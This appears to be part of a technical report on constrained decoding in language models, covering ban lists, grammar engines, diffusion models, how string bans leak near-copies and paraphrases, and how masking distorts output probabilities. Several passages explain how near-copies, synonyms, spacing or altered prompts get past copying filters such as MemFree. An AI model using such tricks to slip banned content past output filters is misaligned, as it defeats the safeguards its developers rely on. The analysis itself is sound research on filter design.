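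The worked example uses a strength of 0.2, which multiplies the probability by 0.01. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, *tapestry* is on the ban list, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99 after "The art of". The penalty reduces this to 0.0099. The next most likely token, *Mural*, has a probability of 0.0005, less than a tenth of that, so the filter discards *Mural* and the software draws *tapestry* again. To avoid an endless loop, the sampler then ignores this violation and keeps the word. Paech and colleagues want this behaviour because an essay on tapestries needs the word. But it also means the sampler allows a repeated violation whenever the redraw produces the same first token.

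In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues also tried a stricter method that compares the stem of each completed word with the forbidden stems. If they match, it goes back to the word's first token and permanently masks that token at that position, so the number of retries is finite. With this method, Gemma followed the rules on 96.4% of the cards, a little less often than with the fixed list, but its descriptions were easier to guess than those it wrote under instructions alone. The mask still blocks some allowed words at that position. For example, after a failed *catatonic*, *cathedral* is unavailable there if its first token is also *cat*.

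Backtracking is slow because the model writes text that the software then deletes. Paech and colleagues found that tokens per second fell by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96%, or about 25-fold, with 8,000. They consider these worst cases, since few applications need such long lists. As with rejection sampling, an application that shows text as it arrives has to hold some of it back, but here only the most recent words.

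### Grammars

Some rules concern the structure of the whole output. In JSON, every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, and brackets can be nested to any depth. A finite automaton can't check this because it has too few states to count an unlimited number of open brackets. The rule can be written as a *context-free grammar*, which is a set of definitions that may refer to themselves. For example, a list can be defined as an opening bracket, some values separated by commas, and a closing bracket, where a value may be another list.

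The program that checks text against a grammar is a *parser*. It keeps a stack, which is a record of everything still open, with the most recent item on top. An ordinary parser reads a finished text and accepts or rejects it. For grammar-constrained decoding, it has to work incrementally and report after each token which tokens could come next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define these exactly. If $x$ is the text so far, $V$ the vocabulary and $L$ the set of texts that the grammar accepts, the permitted tokens, after which the text can still be completed, are

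$$c(x) = \{\, v \in V : \text{there is a text } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L \,\}.$$

Suppose the output must be a JSON object and the model writes `{"a": [1]}`. The model might produce these ten characters as six tokens. The table shows the situation before the first token and after each one.

| Token just drawn | What the grammar needs next | Permitted, for example | Masked, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
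| none yet | an opening brace | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and `[` |
| `{"` | the rest of a key | `a` and `":` | `"}` |
| `a` | more of the key, or its closing quote | `b` and `":` | `"}` and `",` |
| `":` | a value | ` [` and `1` | `}` and `,` |
| ` [` | an item, or the closing bracket | `1` and `]}` | `}` and `,` |
| `1` | more digits, a comma, or the closing bracket | `2` and `]}` | `}` and `]]` |
| `]}` | nothing | the end marker | `}` and `a` |

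Several of these tokens span more than one of the grammar's units. The token `{"` is an opening brace plus the first character of a key, and `]}` closes both the list and the object. Whether `]}` is permitted depends on the stack. Here the list is directly inside the object, so both can close. If the list were inside another list, the software would have to mask `]}` and permit `]]`. The meaning of the token `":` depends on its position. After `{"a` it ends the key, but after ` [` it would start a new string whose first character is a colon, which is also legal.

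Parsers usually rely on a separate program, the *lexer*, to group characters into *terminals* such as numbers, strings and punctuation. Park and colleagues prepare a table that lists, for every lexer state and every token in the vocabulary, the sequences of terminals that the token could produce. During generation, the software looks up which of these sequences the parser would accept.

The table also has to cover unfinished terminals. In JSON, `t` can only be the start of `true`, so if the grammar requires a number, the software must mask `t` immediately, even though it is not yet a complete terminal. If the software checked only finished terminals, it would allow `t` and then have no valid way to continue.

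Errors in this table can block valid tokens or let invalid ones through. Park and colleagues found existing engines that masked tokens the grammar permits. According to Li and colleagues, an engine called SynCode saves time by checking only the first two terminals of each token, so it fails to mask some invalid tokens. For example, `]}]` has three terminals, and SynCode would miss an error in the third.

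### How fast the engines are

Running the parser on every token at every step would be slow because vocabularies are large. Li and colleagues count 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, 151,000 for Qwen and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Engines therefore do as much work as possible before generation starts. According to Park and colleagues, developers in 2025 could choose between engines that took more than a second per token and engines that needed more than half an hour to prepare for a new grammar. Their engine, GreatGramma, prepared about 18 times faster on average than a comparable one and then took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

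That is still noticeable when a small model may need only about 10 milliseconds to produce a token. Li and colleagues removed most of the remaining work in August 2026. They proved that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly those parser stacks on which the token is legal. Their engine merges the automata for all tokens into one and reads the current stack once to get the complete mask, so the time per step no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary. The engine computed masks up to 700 times faster than earlier engines for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON with a prescribed layout. Complicated grammars take a long time to prepare, so Li and colleagues suggest that model developers prepare them once and share the results.

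Asadulaev took the opposite approach in October 2026 and stored almost nothing. His engine reruns every token through the automaton at each step, using the graphics processor to handle all the tokens in parallel. This takes 7 to 18 microseconds, about a thousandth of the time the model takes, and reduces the memory for a grammar from as much as 1.5 GB to about 3 MB.

A mask can make generation faster. When the format permits only one continuation, such as the next key in a record with fixed keys, the software can write the text without running the model. In Asadulaev's test of six JSON records on a laptop, 31% of the tokens were forced in this way. The engine finished in 1.89 seconds, against 2.41 for a standard engine that also skips forced text and 3.34 for the same engine without skipping. These are small tests by a single author on one machine, but skipping forced text saves time on other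 hardware too.

A text that could be completed in principle may still hit the length limit halfway through a value. To avoid this, Asadulaev's engine also computes the smallest number of tokens needed to finish from each state and permits a token only if a valid ending still fits. Under tight limits, all 90 test outputs were valid with this rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it.

### Models that fill in blanks in any order

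The methods so far are for models that write from left to right, so each check can rely on a finished beginning. *Diffusion language models* instead start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. (Papers on these models call a blank a "mask", which is unrelated to the masks in this report.) In each round, the model gives a separate probability distribution for every blank. The software draws a token for each blank independently, keeps some of the tokens, usually those with the highest confidence scores, and turns the rest back into blanks.

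Masking each position separately doesn't work when the software draws the positions independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the masks have to allow a decimal point in either position. Independent draws can then put a point in both, producing "..", which is not a number.

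They solve this by drawing all the positions jointly, using an automaton for the rule. Suppose the only characters are 1 and the point, the string ".." is invalid, and the model gives the point a probability of 0.4 in the first position and 0.5 in the second. The software first works backwards. After a 1, either character is acceptable, so the chance of a valid ending is 1. After a point, only a 1 is acceptable, so the chance is 0.5. The software then multiplies each first character's probability by the chance of a valid ending: $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ for the 1 and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ for the point. It rescales these to 0.75 and 0.25 and draws the first character with those probabilities. It then draws the second from the characters the automaton still permits. The string ".." never appears, and the valid strings "11", "1." and ".1" keep their original proportions of 3 to 3 to 2.

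Working through a longer text one position at a time would waste these models' main advantage, which is filling many positions at once. Dang and Ermon therefore sample the automaton's state at the midpoint first. Given that state, the two halves are independent, and the software can split each again in parallel, so 256 positions take about 8 rounds.

Dang and Ermon tested the method on a benchmark in which a model has to turn requests into function calls. With the 7-billion-parameter model Dream, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% when the software always took the most probable valid output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it drew at random. The method added less than 5% to the time taken. The random draw is exact only within a single round. Dang and Ermon note that drawing exactly from the model's distribution over finished outputs, restricted to the valid ones, is intractable.

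Grammars are harder still, because the parser has to check a text with gaps in it. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) considers the output "123", then a gap, then "789". The gap might contain more digits, making the whole output one number, or a space, making it two. Or "789" might be the end of a variable name such as "x789". The method builds an automaton that accepts all these readings and drops any that another already covers. According to Dang and Ermon, existing grammar-based methods draw candidate tokens and then check whether the text could still be completed. If nearly all the candidates fail, such a method can run out of tries before finding a valid one.

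## Why banned strings come back as near-copies and paraphrases

Software can enforce a ban on a string perfectly and still fail to do what the ban's author wanted. Suppose a company bans the sentence "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" to keep the meeting time secret. The ban gives that sentence probability zero but permits "The meeting is Tuesday, 12 pm", which reveals the same time.

A string ban blocks any output that contains the banned string, which software can detect by reading the output's characters. But whoever wrote the ban wants to exclude outputs that convey certain content. Paraphrases and near-copies, which differ from the banned string in a few characters or words, can convey that content without containing the string, so the ban misses them. The ban also blocks innocent text that contains the string without conveying the content.

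### Where the banned phrase's probability goes

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to a phrase, 0.1 to a near-copy of it, and 0.3 to all harmless outputs together. Banning the phrase leaves a total of 0.4, and rescaling divides each remaining probability by 0.4. The near-copy rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and the harmless outputs from 0.3 to 0.75.

The ban still helps here, because the total probability of unwanted text falls from 0.7 to 0.25. In general, if the phrase has probability $b$ and its near-copies have probability $n$, the total changes from $b + n$ to $n/(1-b)$, which is never larger. But the ban achieves little if near-copies already accounted for most of the unwanted probability, and nothing if the model had no harmless alternative.

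This calculation rescales probabilities once, over whole outputs, as rejection sampling does. A mask can do worse. Suppose the near-copy differs from the banned phrase only in its last token, while the harmless outputs start with a different token. The mask acts only at the last token, so the model still starts the phrase 70% of the time and can then only finish with the near-copy's ending. The near-copy's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and the model produces unwanted text as often as before.

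Real models can give near-copies a lot of probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B with 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby* and computed how likely it was to continue with the book's next 50. The exact continuation had probability 0.1431. All continuations within five token edits of it, including the exact one, had a total probability of at least 0.716. Cooper and colleagues did not ban anything, but by the formula above, if only the exact continuation were rejected, the remaining near-copies would still have a total probability of at least 0.67.

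For 1,289 passages of the novel, the larger Llama 2 70B had zero probability of producing the exact text because top-k sampling had dropped one of the passage's tokens. It still had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a near-copy of each passage, and in some cases that chance was above 85%. One typical difference was a space after a dash. Banning the exact 50-token passage would have no effect in these cases. But a near-copy usually contains shorter runs of the original, so banning shorter runs should work better.

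### A ban on ten-token sequences

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a ban of this kind and measured how much copying remained. They used the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of text. Their method, MemFree, uses *n-grams* (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens), with $n$ set to 10. Before adding a token, MemFree checks whether the 10-gram that would end with it is in the stored training text. If so, it masks the token and tries the next most probable one.

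The lookup uses a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. For each 10-gram it stores, the software computes seven positions in the row and writes a 1 at each. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the seven positions again and reports a match if all of them hold a 1. A stored 10-gram always matches, since nothing changes a 1 back to a 0. Other 10-grams match by accident about 1% of the time, when stored ones have put 1s in all seven of their positions. Ippolito and colleagues stored only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which kept the filter at 1.6 GB instead of the 40.5 GB needed to store them all.

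The filter guarantees that no stored 10-gram appears in the new text. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced its training text exactly for more than 12,000 test passages without the filter and for four with it. Those four were too rare in the Pile for the filter to include.

To look for near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues gave models of four sizes 50-token prompts from the Pile and had them write the next 50 tokens, always choosing the most probable permitted one. They compared the results with the real continuations using two measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share, and identical texts score 1. The other measure is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They classed a BLEU score above 0.75 as approximate copying, a threshold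 they chose by reading examples.

Larger models wrote continuations more similar to the originals when there was no ban, but with the ban the average BLEU score was close to 0.6 at every model size, which is well below an exact copy but still a large overlap. The test deliberately included many passages that occur often in the Pile, so the average probably overstates how often ordinary users would see copying.

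Some outputs remained almost identical to the source even with the ban. In one, the model had to continue a numbered list from 293 to 312, and its answer's similarity to the source was 0.95 with the ban and 1 without it. Many, but not all, of the closest copies were lists of numbers. For 0.16% of the outputs, the ban raised the similarity by more than 0.1. This can happen when the mask removes a token that belongs to another stored text and the next candidate belongs to the source.

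### How small changes satisfy the ban

The mask led the models to make small changes to the text they copied, though they had not been told to disguise it. One output misspelled "Wildlife" as "Wildife", and others changed "claim" to "claims" or "Quarter" to "quarter". In a passage from a novel, the filter ruled out "said" and then "replied", and the model wrote "answered". Models also changed spaces and punctuation, and replaced "and" with "&".

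When the mask removes the source's next token, the most probable remaining tokens are often other spellings or synonyms, because the text so far still closely matches the source. Ippolito and colleagues describe this as models "cheating" the filter, though it doesn't require any intention to evade the filter.

Changing one token also lets the model copy the next nine exactly without triggering the filter, because every 10-gram that includes the changed token differs from the source. A copy of a 50-token passage therefore needs only about five changed tokens. Most of the outputs that Ippolito and colleagues examined needed fewer than five. They also found that altered prompts could get memorised code past the filter of a deployed programming assistant.

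### Later tests

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested MemFree on Llama 2 models with news articles in the prompt. In one output, the ban changed "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season" and removed spaces between words. Some matches were missed because the stored article had a space before every comma and the output did not.

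In another of their examples, an article about deaths in pregnancy in Peru, the ban cut the longest matching run from 139 words to 4. But the similarity in meaning between the output and the article, as scored by a second model, fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. Whether this is a failure depends on the ban's purpose. American copyright law doesn't protect facts, and Wei and colleagues want a model to retain the facts in a blocked article. If the ban were meant to keep those facts secret, the same output would be a failure.

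Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, using Llama 3.1 8B after training it further on news articles. With MemFree, the longest run copied from the true continuation fell from 542 characters to 73 for *New York Times* articles, and from 314 to 164 for a set of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. But the number of edits needed to turn the outputs into the source rose only slightly, because most of the text around each altered token stayed the same.

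Zhang and colleagues' own method, BloomScrub, searches a finished output for copied runs and asks a second model to rewrite them, several times if necessary. This cut the longest run to 54 and 50 characters on the two sets and moved the text much further from the source. MemFree's near-copies therefore arise partly because a mask acts late, whereas a model that rewrites the whole text can restructure its sentences. BloomScrub still checks only for copied strings, and Zhang and colleagues leave the copying of content in other words as an open problem.

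A high similarity score does not prove copying either. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applied the 0.75 BLEU threshold to Python functions, without any ban. OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but a reference model with less exposure to that code did so for 1.2%. OLMo-3-32B passed the threshold where the reference model did not for only 0.5% of the functions. Much of the overlap was therefore code that a model can write without having memorised the function. The same applies to the list of numbers from 293 to 312, which anyone could continue. Ippolito and colleagues' scores are good evidence that similar text survives the ban, but weaker evidence of how much of it the models had memorised.

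### The pressure that a mask leaves in place

Copied training text is an extreme case, because the model has a long original to follow. The same problem can arise with single words that a question strongly suggests. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied prompts that ask for a one-word answer but forbid the obvious word, such as a request for the capital of France without using "Paris".

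Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts of this kind, including idioms, facts and deliberately strange sentences, and tested them on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He first measured the probability of the obvious word without the instruction, adding the probabilities of its capitalised and lower-case forms, and called this the *semantic pressure*. He then added the instruction and sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in total.

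| Probability of the word without the instruction | Answers that used the word despite the instruction |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 44% |

To see where the instruction took effect, Rana converted the model's internal state into token probabilities after each of its 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27), as if that layer were the last. The forbidden word had almost no probability until about layer 22. In runs that avoided the word, its probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, while in runs that used it, the probability kept rising.

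For prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the word's probability at the last layer averaged 0.93 or 0.94 in both groups without the instruction. With the instruction, it averaged 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it didn't. Part of this gap exists by definition, because a run counts as a failure only if the model outputs the word.

Rana then replaced the late-layer state with the state from a run without the instruction. In the successful cases, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. In the failed cases, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had made the late layers give the word a higher probability. Across all the prompts, naming the word raised its probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

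A mask acts after the last layer, so it doesn't change the model's internal state at the step where it removes a word. If the model gives the word a probability of 0.86, the mask multiplies the probability of everything else by about seven. The same state may also make another spelling, the first piece of the word or a synonym likely, and these would gain most from the rescaling. But Rana used no mask, so the experiment can't show whether a near-copy or a harmless answer would replace the word. It also covered only one fairly small model and one-word answers, which leave little room for paraphrase. A direct test would be to mask every spelling of the word, rerun the same 2,500 prompts and count how many answers still conveyed it.

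### Can a ban on strings exclude a meaning?

The evidence so far suggests a general argument with four premises:

1. The software decides whether to block an output by looking only at its characters.
2. People can express the unwanted meaning in so many ways that no rule about characters covers them all without also blocking a lot of harmless text.
3. The model gives at least one of the expressions that the rule misses a probability above zero.
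4. Masking or rejecting other outputs does not lower the probability of that expression.

Banning strings therefore can't reduce the probability of their meaning to zero without also blocking a lot of harmless text.

The first premise is true of every string ban and causes problems even for very short outputs. The word "yes", for example, can be harmless or reveal a secret, depending on the question. The third premise holds for any model with finite logits, although sampling cut-offs such as top-k can remove an expression by chance. The fourth follows from arithmetic, because both methods divide the probabilities of permitted outputs by a number no larger than one.

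The disagreement is therefore about the second premise. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. That is too many to list, but it doesn't prove the premise, because a small automaton can cover infinitely many strings. Most of the variants are also nonsense that the model would almost never write. A stronger reason to accept the premise is that people and models can switch to synonyms, another language or an agreed code, which need not share any characters with the original. Ippolito and colleagues doubt that anyone could anticipate every such style, and expect the task to become harder as models improve.

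The second premise fails when a developer permits only a short list of approved outputs, as PackMonitor does with software package names. Someone can then review the whole list, and the ban on recommending packages that don't exist is complete. This works because a package name means the same thing whatever the question was. An approved list of "yes" and "no" would not protect a secret, because what those answers reveal depends on the question.

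The argument shows only that the unwanted meaning keeps some probability, which could be as small as one in a billion. In the first numerical example, the ban cut the unwanted total by almost two thirds, which may be well worth doing. How much remains depends on the model and the prompt, so someone has to measure it.

### When the target really is a string

Some bans are meant to exclude only an exact string. For example, many vocabularies contain control tokens, such as a marker that opens the user's turn, and the surrounding software responds to the token itself. Masking that token completely prevents the model from producing it. The same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens have no effect unless a later program converts the text back into tokens and turns those characters into the control token.

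The same is true of fixed formats such as JSON, where a nearly valid record is useless. Some limits on protected text also concern exact strings. If a publisher's contract forbids quotations longer than 50 characters, software can enforce that rule exactly. BloomScrub can refuse to answer when rewriting fails to remove a long quotation. With this option on, Zhang and colleagues found no quotations longer than 50 characters in any response.

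Whether banning a password's exact string is enough depends on who or what will use the output. If another program will read it, the ban is enough, because one wrong character makes the password useless. But if a person will read it, the model could put spaces between the characters and the person could still type the password correctly. A string ban is therefore complete only if near-copies can't do the harm that the ban is meant to prevent.

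### Wider bans and the innocent text they block

When near-copies do matter, the developer can widen the ban. The option with the fewest drawbacks is to ignore capital letters, spaces and punctuation when comparing texts, as Zhang and colleagues do. This catches some of the easiest alterations and blocks little extra text, because two passages that differ only in these ways usually mean the same thing. It doesn't catch misspellings or synonyms.

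Another way is to ban shorter runs. Wei and colleagues tried three lengths of n-gram on a set of news articles. The second column of the table gives the chance that a method's output was less similar to the source than that of another, randomly chosen method. The last two columns give scores out of 100 for answering factual questions about the blocked articles and about other news articles.

| Banned n-grams | Chance of lower similarity | Questions on blocked articles | Questions on other articles |
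|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.2% | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| $n = 24$ | 43.0% | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| $n = 12$ | 48.4% | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| $n = 6$ | 63.0% | 47.3 | 53.9 |

Banning shorter runs reduced similarity more, but at $n = 6$ the model answered questions about the blocked articles noticeably worse. The model still produced near-copies at every run length. The ban also damaged unrelated text. When asked about a company's spending, the unrestricted model correctly wrote "$12,000", while the model with the ban wrote "$12,00".

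Ippolito and colleagues estimated the damage from their 10-gram ban by checking how many correct answers in standard tests it would block. Among summaries of American bills, 88.6% contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often part of the name of a law. Accidental matches in the Bloom filter explain much of this figure. A 200-token summary contains 191 overlapping 10-grams, so a 1% error rate would by itself block something in about 85% of such summaries. Enlarging the filter from 1.6 GB to about 2.4 GB would cut the error rate to 0.1%, according to the formula that Ippolito and colleagues use.

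A larger filter would not help with text that is common, such as the album title *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band*. The ban also affects some languages much more than others. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so words in other languages take more tokens and a 10-gram covers less text. In a Russian test, the filter matched 43% of the 10-grams in the correct answers, compared with 5% in the English version.

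Developers can exempt text that they are happy for the model to repeat. Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving sources such as Wikipedia and legal documents out of the filter. BloomScrub's rewriting model can also keep a long name that can't be sensibly rephrased, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which Zhang and colleagues count as 62 characters. But allowing this left quotations of more than 50 characters in 10.9% of the responses based on *New York Times* articles. Refusing to answer in those cases removed all of these quotations but lowered the average relevance score from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5.

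## How masking changes the odds among permitted outputs

A ban can also change how often a model writes permitted outputs. In the two-letter example from the first section, where only outputs that end in *a* are permitted, rejection sampling returns *ba* eleven times as often as *aa*, as the unrestricted model does. With a mask, the model writes *aa* nine times as often as *ba*.

The order reverses because the mask removes *b* only at the second step, after the model has chosen *a*. The model starts 90% of its outputs with *a*, and nearly all of these would normally become the forbidden *ab*. The mask moves all the probability of *ab* to *aa* and none to *ba*.

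### The size of the distortion

Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that a masked sampler gives to a whole output $y$, and let $\alpha_t$ be the permitted mass at step $t$ on the way to that output. At every step, masking divides the drawn token's probability by $\alpha_t$. For a permitted output, as *Constrained Decoding* shows, the steps multiply to

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}.$$

The restricted target divides the same $P(y)$ by the acceptance rate $G$. The ratio between the two is therefore

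$$\frac{Q(y)}{P^{*}(y)} = \frac{G}{\prod_t \alpha_t}.$$

The model's probability $P(y)$ cancels out, so the distortion depends only on how much probability the mask removed along the output's path. For *aa*, the product of the permitted masses is 0.01 and the ratio is 0.108/0.01 = 10.8, so masking produces *aa* with probability 0.9 instead of 0.083. For *ba*, the product is 0.99 and the ratio is about 0.11, so masking produces *ba* with probability 0.1 instead of 0.917.

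Multiplying $Q(y)$ by the product of permitted masses for $y$ gives $P(y)$, and $P(y)$ summed over all permitted outputs is $G$. So if the masked sampler always reaches a finished output, $G$ is the average of this product over the outputs it writes. Masking overproduces the outputs whose product is below $G$, which are the ones where the mask removed the most probability along the path.

### A grammar for five-digit strings

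The standard illustration comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1, for a total of 17. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each of five steps. Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32, and the restricted target gives each permitted string probability 1/17.

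The mask allows both digits at the first step, so half of the outputs start with 0. Those outputs can only continue with four more zeros.

| Output | Product of permitted masses | Probability with a mask | Restricted target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 | 8.5 |
| each of the 16 others | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues also tested the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, asking it for a binary string that ends in 1. About 90% of its unrestricted answers ended in 1, compared with only 30% with the mask. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and the grammar forced every string that started with 0 to become 00000, which violates the prompt. That alone limits the success rate to about 50%. The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the fixed length. Without a mask, the model can satisfy the prompt by stopping after any 1, but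 the grammar makes it stop after the fifth digit, even if that digit is 0.

Rejection sampling would almost never return 00000 here, because in the paper's illustrative figures the model stops after that string with a probability of $10^{-8}$.

### Future validity

To draw from the restricted target one token at a time, software would need to know how likely each token is to lead to a permitted output. The *future validity* of a partial text $h$, written $\Phi(h)$, is the probability that the unmasked model will complete $h$ into a permitted output. The name comes from *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026); Park and colleagues call the same quantity expected future grammaticality. Before the first token, $\Phi(h)$ equals the acceptance rate $G$.

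The exact rule weights each token by the future validity of the text it would create:

$$P^{*}(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v \mid h)\,\Phi(hv)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid h)\,\Phi(hw)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the model, continuing from $h$, draws $v$ next and still ends in a permitted output. The denominator sums this probability over all tokens. In the five-digit example with equal probabilities, the future validity is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The rule therefore gives a first digit of 0 the correct probability, $\frac{1/32}{1/32 + 1/2} = 1/17$. Masking replaces every positive future validity with 1, so it treats a start that has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a permitted output the same as one that is certain to.

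Computing future validity exactly means adding up the probabilities of all permitted continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ ways to continue for 20 tokens. A program can often make such a sum manageable by merging all the paths that lead to the same state of an automaton or parser. Park and colleagues explain that this fails here because a neural network's next-token probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so two texts in the same grammatical state can differ in future validity.

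Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, even if the neural network is replaced by fixed token probabilities that don't depend on context. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for that. Counting is involved because, if all tokens are equally likely, the future validity over a given length is the fraction of continuations that are permitted.

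For small artificial languages, software can list every permitted string and measure the distortion. Nie and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same group of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance between the masked distribution and the restricted target was between 0.17 and 0.68 for JSON languages with 3 to 24 permitted strings, and 0.996 for balanced brackets of length 16, nested at most three deep.

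The bracket result is extreme because the unrestricted model had only about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a permitted string. Another of the paper's tests on the same bracket language gave 0.418, so the size of the distortion depends heavily on the set-up as well as the grammar.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, does not remove this distortion. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves the large model's probabilities, so the method is usually described as lossless. Nie and colleagues prove that with a mask, the standard version preserves the masked distribution, not the large model's distribution restricted to permitted outputs. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the measured outputs were within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

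### A single banned word

Masking can distort the odds even without an unusual grammar. Suppose a developer has banned the word *microwave* and a user asks how to reheat soup. The model starts half of its answers with "Put it in the" and half with "Warm it on the". After the first opening, it would continue with *microwave* 90% of the time and *oven* 10%. After the second, it always continues with *stove*.

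| Answer | No ban | Mask | Restricted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the microwave | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the oven | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Warm it on the stove | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The mask removes nothing until the last word, so the two openings stay at 50/50. Every answer that would have ended in *microwave* now ends in *oven*, which makes *oven* ten times as common as before. In the restricted target, *stove* is still ten times as likely as *oven*, as in the unrestricted model, so the probability of the first opening falls from 50% to about 9%.

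### When masking leaves the odds alone

Nie and colleagues show that a masked step is exact if and only if every permitted token has the same future validity, which is the probability that the model would go on to complete a permitted output without masking. Masking does not distort the odds among whole outputs when the product of the permitted masses, the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, is the same for every permitted output.

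Masking gives permitted outputs the same relative odds as rejection sampling if the rule only requires the text to open with a curly brace, because the mask acts before the outputs diverge and rescales them all by the same factor. The odds also match when the choice is between labels that are each a single token. If a banned token has the same probability at every step, outputs of equal length keep their relative odds, but longer outputs become more likely relative to shorter ones. For example, if the banned token has a 1% probability at each step, the probability of avoiding it throughout is 0.90 over 10 tokens and 0.37 over 100. The odds of the 100-token output relative to the 10-token one are therefore about 2.5 times as high under masking as under rejection sampling, which discards more long texts because they have more chances to contain the banned token.

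The distortion is also small when the model rarely breaks the rule. Each permitted mass is at most 1, so masking never gives a permitted output less than the model's own probability, $P(y) = G \times P^{*}(y)$. Each permitted output therefore keeps at least $G$ times its probability under the restricted target, and the total variation distance is at most $1 - G$. If 99% of the unrestricted outputs pass the check, masking changes the probability of any group of outputs by at most one percentage point relative to the target.

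This is a good reason to describe the required format in the prompt even when a mask will enforce it, because the description usually makes the model comply more often. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excludes masking without format guidance in the prompt from its experiments because that combination produced incoherent text.

### Is the restricted target the right standard?

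Calling the difference a distortion assumes that developers should want the restricted target. The argument for it is that banning one output gives no reason to change the odds between two others. This is convincing when someone needs a varied sample. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* describes software testers who use a language model to write many input files and then check whether the tested program fails. The files must be valid, or the program will reject them at once, and varied, or they will all test the same code. Drawing more files with a mask didn't bring the sample closer to the restricted target. Files from a sampler that did come closer made the tested programs run more of their code.

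In the soup example, the restricted target also seems better. The model gave *oven* a low probability, presumably because soup rarely goes in the oven, but with the mask it made up half of the advice. The restricted target avoids this by changing text that comes well before the ban, which is not always desirable. Suppose an assistant summarises customers' complaints and its developer has banned a swear word. Summaries that quote the angriest customers are the most likely to contain the word, so the restricted target would quote those customers less often. A mask would change only the word and not the choice of quotations. The mask is better here because the developer presumably wanted cleaner language, not a milder picture of the complaints.

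Masking preserves the odds of each opening up to the point where the ban applies, while the restricted target preserves the odds between complete permitted outputs. No sampler can do both when the unmasked model is more likely to continue some openings into permitted outputs than others.

The restricted target also preserves the odds between texts, which may differ from the odds between meanings. *Constrained Decoding* reports a small experiment that prompted four models to label film reviews *Positive* or *Negative*, but used a mask that permitted only ten other words, such as *Good*, *Favorable*, *Bad* and *Critical*. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. A model that gives *Positive* high odds over *Negative* need not give *Good* equally high odds over *Critical*. Switching from masking to the restricted target would probably not have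 recovered the loss, because the two can differ only slightly when answers are one word long.

Neither the masked model nor the restricted target always gives more correct answers. In the two-letter example, if *ba* is the correct answer, the unrestricted model is right 9.9% of the time, the masked model 10%, and the restricted target 91.7%. If *aa* is correct instead, the figures are 0.9%, 90% and 8.3%.

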